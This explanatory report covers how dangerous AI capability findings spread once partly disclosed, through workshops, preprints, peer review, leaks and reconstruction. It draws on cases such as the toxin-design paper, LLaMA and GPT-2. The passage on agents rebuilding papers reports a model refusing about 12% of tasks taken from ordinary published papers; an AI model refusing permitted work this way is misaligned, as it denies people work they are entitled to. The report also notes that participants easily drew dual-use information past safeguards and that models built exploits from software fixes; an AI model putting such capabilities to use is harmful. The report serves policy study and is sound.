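# Controlling the spread of dangerous AI capability findings once they have been partly disclosed

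## Information hazards and how AI findings reach the public

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes shows how a system can help a person do serious harm, for example by breaking into computer networks or supplying expertise about dangerous pathogens. Researchers, conferences, journals and governments can restrict such a result by cutting details, limiting who may read it, delaying it or declining to publish it. They often decide only after a talk or a preprint (a manuscript posted online before journal review), when some of the content is already public or a limited audience knows all of it. This partial disclosure changes what a restriction can do.

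In a typical case, a team finds that a chatbot, given the right instructions, can do most of a task that could hurt many people and that used to require a trained specialist. The team describes the result to perhaps sixty people at a workshop. Two months later it submits the full manuscript to a conference, and one reviewer, who accepts the statistics, asks whether the paper should be published at all.

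For a conference talk, Sean Ekins, who owns a drug-discovery company, and his colleagues switched the company's AI model from finding medicines to designing toxic molecules. They later described the exercise in an article. Despite reviews and efforts to censor it, the article went online by mistake and stayed free to read for a month. Government agencies and the press noticed it, and people with malicious purposes asked Ekins for the technology, which he refused to give them. His account appears in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), the proceedings of a workshop on how to publish computational biology. Ekins said he had no training in such questions and, because he ran the company, no oversight. He also said he would probably not have published if he had foreseen what followed.

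### Bostrom's typology

The usual term for the reviewer's worry is "information hazard", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. The restriction to true information matters in practice because people can counter harmful falsehoods, such as bad medical advice, by correcting them, but they can't do that with accurate instructions.

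Bostrom classified these hazards by the harm they do and also by the way the information travels. The harms run from a spoilt film ending to what he called an enemy hazard, in which an adversary obtains information and becomes more dangerous. Nearly all disputes about hazardous AI research concern enemy hazards. As for how information travels, he listed six modes, of which data, ideas and attention matter most to a decision about publishing. (The other modes concern bad examples that people imitate, what a message gives away about its sender, and the effect of vivid wording.)

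Reused exam questions can illustrate three kinds of information hazard. Suppose a teacher reuses questions from old exams. A pupil who learns this can look for the old papers, even if nobody has passed on a single question. This is an idea hazard, in which a general idea creates a risk without any detailed specification. The answer key is a data hazard, because the danger lies in its specific contents. Now suppose the old papers have sat unread in the school library for years, and the teacher puts up a notice telling pupils to leave them alone. The notice reveals nothing secret, but it prompts pupils to take the papers. Bostrom called this an attention hazard, in which pointing people to a potent idea or piece of data raises the risk even when it is already "known".

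His own examples include the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, which is a data hazard, and the thought that fission could drive a bomb, which is an idea hazard. A demonstration that such a bomb works makes it more likely that someone else will set out to build one. He argues that attention hazards arise because an adversary has countless ways to do harm and must find out which would work best, so a careful public discussion of the worst vulnerabilities makes that search easier. "This is already on the internet" is therefore an incomplete defence of a paper. Clumsy suppression can backfire for a similar reason, since an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable.

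Bostrom described his work as a catalogue of harms. He did not try to estimate how common or serious these harms are, or to weigh them against the benefits of the same information. A reviewer who calls a paper an information hazard has therefore identified a risk, but still has to weigh it against the paper's benefits.

Hazardous findings are hard to weigh because they usually have good uses too. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use of the company's models, gave the standard example in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) when she said that the information used to make a bioweapon is also used to make the antidote or the vaccine. Much of science counts as dual-use research, which is research that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, so officials have looked for a narrower category. A United States policy of May 2024, which the National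 Academies proceedings quote, singled out "dual use research of concern". This meant life-sciences research that one could reasonably expect to yield knowledge or products that someone could misapply, with little or no modification, to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. An executive order rescinded the policy in May 2025 and called for a replacement. The useful part of the definition is the phrase about modification, because it concerns how much work remains between the finding and the harm. But the definition covered only the life sciences, so it excluded AI results about fraud or network intrusion even while the policy was in force.

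### What a capability finding consists of

A capability finding is a research result showing what an AI system can do, or can be made to do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the areas in which evaluators should look for dangerous capabilities: cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, manipulation, deception, AI research and unconstrained autonomy. It also warns that the worst behaviour found in an assessment is only a lower bound on what the system could do. The definition therefore includes what a system can be made to do, since a finding may concern a new way of drawing a capability out of an old model.

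Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) give a good example of an information hazard in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They had 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments work on eight sets of biosecurity-relevant problems. Some participants had access to large language models and others had only the internet. The longest tasks allowed 13 hours. Novices with the models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information out of the models despite the safeguards. The study used only computer-based tasks and models from 2025 or earlier, so it leaves open whether the same novices could have done anything in a laboratory. In Bostrom's terms, these figures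 carry an idea hazard and an attention hazard rather than a data hazard, because a malicious reader could conclude from them that the attempt may be worth making.

Most findings contain more than figures. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and research groups, pointed out in early work on publication norms that machine-learning research comes apart into components, each of which authors can release separately and to different degrees. For a capability finding the components are roughly these:

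- The claim that a system can do a certain thing, and how well. It fits into the title of a talk.
- The method, meaning how the team got the system to do it: which tools it connected, how it divided the task, whether it retrained the model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguished testing a system for dangerous capabilities from methods for eliciting more dangerous ones, and noted that the latter could be sensitive to share.
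- The data, which include training examples, test questions and the system's outputs. Outputs are easy to overlook. In Ekins's exercise they were designs for toxic molecules.
- The code. Its hazard depends a good deal on how well it scales: Partnership on AI rated code that trains a model on a single graphics processor as much less open to misuse than code that runs easily on hundreds.
- The prompts, the written instructions that the team gave the model. A prompt may be a few lines long, and whoever copies it needs no particular skill.
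- The model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines, retrain it, and do both out of the developer's sight.

Some researchers already publish their findings but withhold the tools that would make misuse easier. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) measures how posts on public platforms come to be cited in the answers of AI search engines, which could help people manipulate those answers. The paper includes the measurements but leaves out the templates for generating content and other tooling. It argues that firms already sell this kind of manipulation, so defenders would learn more from the measurements than manipulators would. That argument is reasonable when firms already sell the manipulation, but it would not justify publishing a finding that nobody yet sells.

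### From internal result to published paper

A finding starts as an internal result, perhaps a log of test runs that a few colleagues have seen. Some organisations review it at this point, using anything from a checklist to a multi-stage process. Others leave this to the researchers.

Research teams tend to give a workshop talk early, because workshops welcome unfinished work and the teams want comments. The audience hears the claim and usually an outline of the method. When the team later submits the paper, reviewers receive the manuscript and often the code. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, forbids reviewers to share submitted code or use it for anything except the review. Reviewers can also flag a paper for ethics review. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) promised not to label flagged submissions publicly, which also avoids an attention hazard, where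 the label itself draws attention to a dangerous finding.

Meanwhile, the researchers may have posted the same manuscript as a preprint. AI researchers mostly use arXiv, a server that receives about 20,000 papers a month and makes them freely available without peer review. The reviewer in the opening case may therefore be deliberating over a paper that has been public for weeks. The team releases code on a repository such as GitHub, and often weights and datasets on Hugging Face, whenever it chooses. These channels differ in how far and how fast they spread material. Press coverage brings only the finding's claim to people who never read preprints. The published paper comes last, if at all. The order varies in practice, and a blog post or social media thread may come first.

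Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison described two routes to publication at the National Academies workshop. On the journal route, a publisher screens the manuscript and peer reviewers assess it before it appears, typically with the AI model released at the same time. On the open route, a preprint server screens the manuscript briefly and releases it at once, and review follows. Weights, code and datasets can come out before submission, with the preprint or later, on virtually any platform. Gitter added that many developers of biological AI tools have no interest in publishing papers and post models and results on their own websites instead.

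A journal editor can refuse a paper, or hold it back while asking for advice. Kenneth Oye of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recalled how Barbara Jasny, then an editor at *Science*, received a manuscript on gene drives, a technique for spreading a genetic change through a wild population. She had no policy for such a case. She consulted several experts, including federal law enforcement, and decided to limit what the journal printed. When researchers post a paper directly to an open server, no one has a comparable role except whoever screens submissions there.

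Publishing through a journal offers less assurance than this contrast might suggest. Journals have carried biomedical research for more than 350 years, but peer review became widespread only in the late twentieth century, and its usual purpose is to judge quality (Sever, 2023, *Biomedical publishing*). Valda Vinson of *Science* told the workshop that journals lack "a good general solution" for borderline cases. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a company that makes DNA to order, said that when his firm and Microsoft wrote up a test of the screening systems meant to catch dangerous orders, each reviewer's opinion depended on that reviewer's tolerance for risk. The most cautious reviewers tended to have outsized influence because information was removed until everyone was satisfied, so a different set of reviewers might well have produced a different paper.

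AI conferences combine features of both routes. Their reviewers can reject a paper, but its authors are often free to post it first. If a conference rejects an already posted paper as hazardous, it withholds little beyond its endorsement, unless the authors have kept back some of the components.

### Why openness is the default

AI researchers publish openly partly out of habit and partly out of self-interest. Partnership on AI counts the field's move to open publication, against pressure from closed academic journals, among its major successes. Careers depend on visible work, and a laboratory that releases its tools early may see others build on them. Openness is also common in other computational fields. Feilim Mac Gabhann of the journal *PLOS Computational Biology* told the National Academies workshop that 98% of published studies share their code, though that figure probably describes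 his own field better than science as a whole.

Open publication has considerable advantages. Outsiders who have the data and code can repeat an experiment, find mistakes in it, and extend it without starting again. When findings are dangerous, people who build defences also need to know what they are defending against, and governments and the public cannot debate a capability they have never heard of. As an example of the harm restriction can do, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told the workshop about gaps in what scientists know about the H5N1 influenza virus now circulating in birds and cows, which she attributed to how hard it has been to do research in that area.

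Many participants at the same workshop, however, stressed that release is immediate, global and permanent, whereas a team that withholds something can still publish it later. For that reason, few defenders of openness treat it as absolute. They argue for a presumption of openness that specific evidence can overturn. Gitter wanted "open science by default" with controlled access for very specific needs. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) would let authors withhold material only under a documented exception, with a review committee whose members are named in the publication, because the exception could otherwise become a cover for selective secrecy.

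AI researchers have disagreed for years about how strong the presumption of openness should be. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley's *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* describes a dinner in March 2019, shortly after OpenAI had withheld the weights of its language model GPT-2. The guests played the review panel of an imaginary company deciding whether to publish an advance consisting of a paper, code, training data and a trained model. In a survey of 20 researchers afterwards, one group held that openness remained best in almost all cases, another favoured review before publication, and a third preferred sharing within trusted groups. The respondents agreed that any restrictions should follow common standards across the field. The sample was tiny and the organisers called the survey unscientific, but the three positions are still recognisable today.

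Withholding findings also makes the danger harder to measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that legal limits and information hazards push researchers who study chemical and biological risks towards harmless stand-in tasks, such as culturing low-risk bacteria, and that much of the relevant data is classified. This gap in the evidence adds to the already substantial uncertainty about how large those risks are, and reviewers must decide whether a paper should be published despite that uncertainty.

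## What counts as partly disclosed

In the opening case, sixty people at a workshop heard a claim and an outline of a method. Two months later, a few conference reviewers received the whole manuscript. The finding was partly disclosed at both points, but the options for restricting it differed. Those options depend on which content has been disclosed, who has it, and whether those people have a duty to keep it confidential.

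A finding that is partly public needs different controls from one that a limited audience knows in full. In the first case, a team has published its result but withheld the method. Anyone can learn that the system has the dangerous capability, so a confidentiality agreement can't keep that secret. The team can still protect the method by keeping the code and prompts on its own machines, turning down requests for them, and checking its later talks and papers for details that would reveal the method. The main risk is reconstruction, in which outsiders work out the method from what the team has published.

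A finding is also partly disclosed when a team has published nothing but twenty editors and reviewers have the full manuscript and code. This can happen if four venues consider the paper in turn, each with an editor and four reviewers. The team can still keep everything from the public, including the claim, or cut details before publication. The main worry is a leak, and guarding the team's own machines does not protect the twenty copies elsewhere, so the useful controls apply to the people who hold them. Editors can remind reviewers of their duty of confidentiality, ask them to delete the files, and keep a list of who had access.

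In most real cases, the components of a finding have been disclosed to different degrees, so it helps to ask the three questions about each component separately. In the opening case, sixty workshop guests who may not have promised confidentiality know the claim, reviewers with a duty of confidence have the manuscript, and the model weights may never have left the laboratory. Someone who says "it's already out" is right about the claim, but not about the weights.

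### The same questions for each channel

| Channel | What gets out | Who has it | Duty of confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed workshop | The claim, usually an outline of the method | A known list of guests | Only if the organiser or speaker asked for one |
| Open talk | The same, plus whatever a recording captures | Anyone who attends or watches | None |
| Journal review | Full manuscript, often data and code | Editors, reviewers, experts they consult | Yes, under the journal's rules |
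| NeurIPS review | Full manuscript, often code | Assigned reviewers and chairs | Yes, under the conference's rules |
| ICLR review | Full manuscript without the authors' names | Anyone | None for the manuscript |
| Preprint | Full manuscript | Anyone | None |
| Code repository | Code, sometimes weights, data or prompts | Anyone, or users whom the owner approves | Only if the owner sets terms |

A closed workshop doesn't necessarily keep what is said there private. Many run under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear as long as they don't reveal who said it. A speaker who wants the content kept private has to ask for that, preferably before the talk. After the talk, the organiser can at least write to everyone who came, which is impossible after an open talk.

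Listeners usually leave a talk without a full copy of what was presented. Bourne, Polka and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Ten simple rules to consider regarding preprint submission* that talks and posters often leave no lasting public record and lack the detail to prove that a scientist made a discovery first. They gave this as a reason to post preprints. For a hazardous finding, these limits are useful because the speaker can still withhold the slides and ask the organiser not to post a recording.

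Journal review leaves the most room for late control. Bourne and colleagues cited a median of about 100 days from submission to acceptance, plus roughly 25 to prepare the article, so a few people have about four months to change it. Editors also choose who those people are. Valda Vinson of *Science* told the National Academies workshop that publishers are poorly placed to identify malicious actors, but can consider geopolitics when choosing reviewers and avoid sending sensitive work to people with links to hostile states. The review period can be long enough to alter a paper substantially. Smith and Sandbrink (2022), in *Biosecurity in an age of open science*, gave the example of two 2014 manuscripts about a newly found toxin, from which gene sequence information was removed after the editors and authors consulted branches of the United States government.

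A machine-learning paper under review may be nearly secret or fully public, depending on the conference. Under NeurIPS's 2025 rules, only the people assigned to a submission could see it during review. NeurIPS then published accepted papers with their reviews, but made rejected papers public only if their authors chose to. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which has similar standing in the field, lets anyone read submissions on the website OpenReview during review, and keeps rejected and withdrawn papers there afterwards, under the rules it used up to and including its 2026 conference.

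An ICLR reviewer who spots a hazard is reading a document that is already public, and rejecting it will not make it less public. ICLR also publishes its reviews, and its review form has included a visible field for flagging a paper to ethics reviewers. Filling in that field may create the attention hazard that NeurIPS tries to avoid by keeping such flags private. It would be better to write privately to the conference chairs, who can still ask the authors not to upload anything more.

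A preprint also makes the whole text public, usually within a day of submission. It can reach a very large audience. Bourne and colleagues reported 148,000 downloads in little over five months for a disputed study of cell-phone radiation, though that paper was not typical. Many journals used to discourage early release by refusing work that had already appeared elsewhere. By 2017 very few still treated a preprint as prior publication, so authors had less reason to delay posting one.

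Code repositories are unusual because owners can choose who has access. GitHub allows private repositories, and Hugging Face lets owners approve users individually before they can download a model. Smith and Sandbrink also pointed to the Harvard Dataverse, an archive where researchers can restrict a file but keep its description searchable, so they get credit for the work without releasing it. A team under pressure from a journal to share its work may have to use such an option. Sara Del Valle of Los Alamos National Laboratory told the National Academies workshop that most journals require authors to release models or code with their results, although Vinson said that editors allow exceptions where release would create risks.

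### How preprint servers screen for dangerous content

Preprint servers screen papers only briefly before making them public. In early 2022, Smith and Sandbrink compared what three servers disclosed about their screening. medRxiv, which takes medical research, was the most explicit. It screened for material that might endanger patients or the public, possibly including dual-use research, and had previously declined work on pathogens of pandemic potential. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it made an exception for work on SARS-CoV-2, on the grounds that scientists needed to learn about new variants quickly.

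bioRxiv, the server for biology, screened for material that might pose "a health or biosecurity risk". Smith and Sandbrink found no public explanation of what would count, and they came across several papers on viral engineering that bioRxiv had accepted, which suggested to them a fairly permissive standard. In arXiv's account of its moderation they found no mention of dual use, safety or security at all. They also knew of at least one paper that bioRxiv had refused over public health concerns and that its authors later posted on arXiv. Theirs was a preliminary comparison of written policies, so it can't show how often moderators stop a dangerous paper.

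The biology and medicine servers have kept the substance of those policies, and bioRxiv still says it screens for health and biosecurity risks. arXiv's public moderation rules mainly concern subject matter and scholarly standards, but Steinn Sigurðsson of arXiv told the National Academies workshop in 2025 that the server now uses AI to flag potentially concerning research. He thought arXiv probably had fewer resources than the large teams that may be searching papers for vulnerabilities to exploit. arXiv's screening matters particularly for capability findings because AI researchers mostly post there, and a screener trained to look for dangerous biology may not recognise a dangerous result about network intrusion.

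Smith and Sandbrink proposed that preprint servers reject any paper whose authors do not declare that it has no dual-use potential. They also suggested that if one server flags a paper, the others should refuse it until suitable experts have reviewed it. Few servers are prominent, so an agreement among them looks feasible, and it would have caught the paper that moved from bioRxiv to arXiv. It would not stop authors from posting papers on their own websites. Smith and Sandbrink also acknowledged that researchers have little reason to choose a server that screens papers over one that posts them immediately, and that funders and institutions would probably have to push them to do so.

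### The toxin-design study, stage by stage

Sean Ekins and his colleagues disclosed their toxin-design exercise first in a conference talk and then through journal review. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited Ekins's company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, to speak about how AI for drug discovery could be misused. The laboratory holds the conference every two years to discuss scientific developments that may affect the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons. The company's model took less than six hours to produce 40,000 candidate molecules that met the team's threshold, including known chemical warfare agents. The team did not make or test any of them.

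The Open Notebook's *Widely Available AI Could Have Deadly Consequences* dates the conference to September 2021. Until then, the company had full control over the finding. It could have declined to run the exercise, or reported the result only to the Swiss government. After the talk, an international group of scientists and disarmament experts knew the claim, but the company still held the molecules, the software and the details of the approach, and could still have decided not to write a paper.

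The team wrote the paper with two specialists in dual-use questions, one of them at Spiez. The checks were more extensive than Ekins's remark about having no oversight suggests. In *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, the slides for his National Academies talk, Ekins noted that Spiez reviewed and approved the text before submission, and that the editor and reviewers cut more details after the team had censored it themselves. But nobody reviewed the exercise before his company ran it. In *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, an undated post from soon after publication, Ekins adds that the team first sent the paper to *Science*, whose editors turned it down, and then to *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

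At this stage the conference audience knew the claim, while the reviewers, two of whom the journal later thanked by name, could see details of the approach that the authors withheld from the published version. Either group could have leaked what it knew, but nothing suggests that anyone did. The authors could still have withdrawn the manuscript, which would have kept the press from hearing of it, and the editors could have demanded deeper cuts.

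The paper appeared in March 2022. According to Ekins's own post, the journal released it early by mistake, before the authors had arranged an embargo (an agreement to keep a finding confidential until a set date), and they learned of the release when blogs picked it up. The journal then made the paper free for a month to make up for the error. The National Academies' account of Ekins's talk reads as if the journal had exposed a secret text for that month.

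The dates fit this version. *Researchers Warn AI for Drug Discovery Could Make Biochemical Weapons* (Hendrix, 2022) covered the paper on 15 March. King's College London, a co-author's university, announced it on 24 March in *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), which is later than one would expect for a planned release.

The authors therefore seem to have lost control over timing because of the mistake. The redactions stayed in place, since the published text was apparently the version the editor and reviewers had already cut. The month of free access probably mattered less than it sounds, because the full manuscript is now free to read in a public archive. By then nobody could restrict the claim, but the company could still withhold the molecules and its software, which it had not licensed to anyone, and the authors could choose what to tell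 the journalists who called.

However, the withheld details may not have been hard to replace. Fabio Urbina, the paper's first author, told Scientific American (*AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*) that the exercise "wasn't any different from something we had done before". Because the method was so close to the company's ordinary work, other drug-discovery companies could probably manage it too. The authors admitted in the paper that they could erase the molecules but not the knowledge of how to recreate them.

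In his early post, Ekins mentioned that people had emailed to ask for the molecules, and said that the company would never share them. In his 2025 account, he said the people who contacted him had malicious aims that included designing chemical weapons. The two accounts are compatible, but both come from Ekins, and the earlier one does not discuss anyone's motives. Some of the people who wrote may only have been curious. The remaining control was the company's refusal to share the molecules, which could stop only people who were unable to do the work themselves.

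The publicity also reached people who work on preventing such weapons. His slides list contacts in 2022 with the White House, the FBI and the Australia Group, an informal group of countries that coordinates export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. In the early post he defended publication as a way to raise the issue, but in the slides he asks whether the work should have been published at all. Nobody can say whether the publicity did more good than harm, since people tempted to misuse the work are harder to count than people alerted to the risk.

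Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues returned to the subject in July 2022 with a letter in the same journal, *A teachable moment for dual-use*, and in February 2023 they published ten recommendations, which Ekins summarised in his slides. Five concern how researchers prepare for and supervise their work: following the Hague Ethical Guidelines for chemists, consulting ethics experts, training computing students, training company scientists, and keeping a person in charge of what the software does. Others limit who can use a tool, through a waiting list, an interface that lets outsiders run a model without receiving a copy, or regulation. Another is to train models on encrypted data.

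None of these measures would have retrieved any information in March 2022. The access controls would have been the most useful, but the company effectively had them already, because it used the software only for projects under its own control. The recommendation that researchers state the dual-use potential of their work in publications, so that others learn to recognise it, is sensible for most papers. But in a paper with a usable method, such a statement could direct a malicious reader to the dangerous part.

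### When the parts are harmless

A reviewer can apply the three questions only to a finding that someone has recognised as dangerous, and people can miss a danger that comes from combining findings. For example, one paper might link A to B, and another, by a team that has never heard of the first, might link B to C. Each paper is harmless alone, but someone who reads both can find a dangerous route from A to C.

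One team might publish a cheap way to retrain a model so that it keeps to a long plan. A second team might report, as reassurance, that current models fail at some harmful task mainly because they lose track of long plans. Neither team has shown a dangerous capability or would see a reason to withhold anything. But someone who reads both papers has a fairly good reason to try the retraining method on the harmful task.

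People have made discoveries by combining published findings. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one set of medical papers described how fish oil changes the blood, while another linked some of the same blood properties to Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of circulation in the fingers. The two sets of papers rarely referred to each other. Using published papers alone, he proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a later clinical trial gave the idea some support. The same method could be used to find things other than medicines.

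Aggregation of this kind leaves nobody clearly responsible. Nobody wrote up the whole route from A to C, so nobody is in a position to withhold its details. The first paper is already public, so the last person who can act is the reviewer of the second, and only if they know the first paper, which may be from another field. If the reviewer asks for cuts, the authors can fairly reply that their half is as harmless as the half published last year. The reviewer can't easily answer without explaining the combination to people who had not thought of it.

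The toxin-design study partly fits this description. In his early post, Ekins listed the ingredients as public data, open-source algorithms and hardware that need not be very powerful, and called them "a potent combination". All of them were available before his company began the exercise, which showed that they worked together. At the National Academies workshop, Lynda Stuart of the Fund for Science and Technology made a related point about releasing a biological model while withholding some of its data. She said a determined actor could retrain the model on a different dataset, while honest users would be left with a less useful tool.

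Researchers increasingly put code, data and laboratory protocols in separate specialised repositories, and Smith and Sandbrink welcomed this because the owners can then restrict only the risky pieces. Separate storage may also make aggregation harder to notice, since whoever decides on access to one piece may not have seen the others. AI systems may also make the pieces easier to combine. As Diane DiEuliis of the National Defense University told the workshop, AI models as well as people can access whatever is public, and a model can search far more papers than a reviewer can read.

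Deliberately splitting information can also protect it. Kenneth Oye described a consortium with members in China, Europe and the United States that screens orders for synthetic DNA for novel dangerous sequences. It encrypts the sensitive sequence data and divides it so that no single party has all of it. The consortium designed the split and can decide who may put the pieces together, but no one can decide who may combine two published papers.

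## How long withheld details stay secret

A research team that withholds its code or prompts can't count on keeping them secret permanently. Someone who has the details may leak them, an outsider may reconstruct them from what the team has published, or another group may reach the same finding independently. The team has some influence over leaks and reconstruction because it chooses how many people get the details and how much to publish, but it has no influence over independent rediscovery.

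### Leaks

A holder is any person or organisation that has the withheld details. A leak is any spread of those details from a holder's copy, whether through deliberate sharing, accidental posting or theft.

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023. It published a paper and the code for running the models, but gave the weights only to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download the weights over a file-sharing network. The source of the leak never became public.

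Each applicant Meta approved was another person who could make the material public, even though each approval may have been reasonable on its own. The licence provided only for consequences after a leak.

A team can't easily reduce the number of people who hold the withheld details later. In *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) notes that the weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. He argues that even a developer who had deleted every copy of a dangerous model might be unable to prove it. A team that asks reviewers to delete their files has the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

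The LLaMA leak shows that leaks can happen quickly, but not how often they happen. People remember the case because the weights got out. Few people would think of the toxin-design paper's reviewers, who apparently leaked nothing, as a case.

### Reconstruction

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a short prompt with fluent text. The Verge reported that OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model and its training data for fear of automated spam and misleading news articles. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

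Outsiders tried to reproduce the full-size GPT-2 before OpenAI released it in November 2019. In June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, said he had trained a model of the same size and would release it. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI, and his copy proved weaker than the original. In August, a little over six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a full-size version that they had trained using free cloud computing worth about $50,000. They reported that it did about as well as OpenAI's on several standard tests.

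They could do this because OpenAI's paper gave the model's size and design and explained how the company had chosen its training text, so they could collect similar text themselves. They mainly lacked computing power. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor and director of research at Nvidia, had told The Verge shortly after the announcement that most academics couldn't get enough computing power but a determined or well-funded group could do so fairly easily. She was right, and the group didn't need its own funds to get it. The publicity may have helped too, since headlines about a model too dangerous to release probably made GPT-2 a more tempting target than an ordinary language model.

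Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers. Shevlane treats coordination as a condition of staged release, because a developer can keep to its schedule only if the other groups that could build the same model agree to wait. Leahy agreed to wait, but Gokaslan and Cohen did not.

A short delay needs less cooperation. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai said it would withhold the weights of its model GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In the meantime, it would give access only to selected security partners (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Hardly anyone could train an equivalent model from scratch in two weeks, so there was little risk that others would reconstruct it before the weights were released.

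Outsiders can reconstruct withheld details far faster when the work takes thought rather than computing. In early 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), which converts website names into numerical addresses. Attackers could have used the flaw to send people to fake sites. Kaminsky told the main software makers privately, and they worked on fixes for months without any known leak. On 8 July they released the fixes together. Kaminsky announced that the flaw existed, withheld the details until a conference talk in early August, and asked other researchers not to speculate in public before then.

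Thirteen days later, Thomas Dullien, a security researcher who wrote as Halvar Flake, published a guess that was essentially right. On the same day, Matasano, a security firm that already knew the details, posted a full explanation that its staff had prepared in advance. The firm soon removed the post, but others had copied it, and working attack code appeared within days.

The details stayed secret for months while outsiders didn't know there was anything to find, but for less than two weeks once skilled people knew that a serious flaw existed and could examine the fixes. A team that announces a dangerous capability but withholds the method is in much the same position as Kaminsky was in July.

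Every security fix risks revealing the flaw it repairs, because it shows what the software maker changed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, says in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) that it ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after shipping a fix, mainly to protect people who are slow to update. AI models have made keeping these reports private less effective. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes without human help.

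Outsiders no longer need a closed model to work out withheld details. *Open-weight models*, a list of work by Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, includes an October 2026 report on GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai had delayed releasing. The model turned Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. However, a fix reveals an unusual amount because it points to the exact lines of code that were wrong. A carefully redacted paper should reveal much less.

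### How well AI agents rebuild papers

Several groups have tested how well AI agents, which are models that can use software and carry out long tasks by themselves, rebuild research from a paper's text. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 20 machine-learning papers. The agents received clarifications from the original authors but could not use their code, and had to write and run everything from scratch. A language model graded the attempts against 8,316 small requirements, and the best agent averaged 21.0%. On three of the papers, people with machine-learning PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts, while OpenAI's model o1 scored 26.6%.

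Newer agents score higher, although the tests differ too much to put their results on one trend line. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on 93 papers from other fields, mostly simulation work in areas such as antenna design, photonics and chemistry. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest mean score, 59%, but it scored above 90%, the threshold for full reproduction, on only 13 papers. For 71 of the 93 papers, no agent scored above 90%. The agents were better at setting up and running a simulation than at producing evidence for the paper's claim. Average scores varied by field, from 34% for radio-frequency filters to 84% for computational materials science.

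Other tests show a similar gap between partial and complete success. In *PRBench* (2026), which uses 30 physics papers, the best agent scored 34% and no agent reproduced a paper from end to end. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) reports that agents struggled to reliably reproduce anything larger than individual estimates from social-science papers.

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) sorted 100 machine-learning papers by what their authors had released and had agents try to reproduce one result from each. The best success rate was 41% for papers released with code, data and weights, 27% for those missing only the weights, and 15% for those missing the code. The comparison between papers with and without code is the most relevant to a team deciding what to withhold, but papers without code may also be harder to reproduce for other reasons, so the missing code may not explain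 the whole drop.

Even the 15% is probably low for today's best agents, since Salunkhe and colleagues left out the Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost. An attempt cost about $12 on average, so an outsider could afford many. Patient people do much better than these agents. Salunkhe and colleagues cite one long-running effort that reproduced 162 of 255 papers, or 64%, without the authors' code.

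People can also work with agents. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a 19-day event in which 1,221 participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers from ICML, a large machine-learning conference. Automated judges found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and counted 266 papers, about 12%, as fully reproduced.

The agents' most common error in *RECLAIM* was to write a paper's method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Successful agents that had to rebuild a method usually made such a check before using much compute. If a team removes the method from a paper but leaves in detailed intermediate results, a reconstructor can use those results to check each step. Cutting some of them may therefore protect the method, although reviewers then have less evidence to assess.

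These scores don't measure the probability that someone will reconstruct a hazardous finding. Researchers wrote the test papers so that readers could follow their work, whereas a team that redacts a paper removes the steps that matter most. On the other hand, a person who wants the harmful capability doesn't have to match the published numbers and can settle for a cruder method that works. They can also combine an agent with their own knowledge and keep trying for months.

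Some models also refuse tasks. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 declined about 12% of those in *PAPERBENCHX*, even though they all came from ordinary published papers. Refusals would slow people who depend on a company's hosted model, but people who run an open model on their own machines can usually train the refusals away.

### Independent rediscovery

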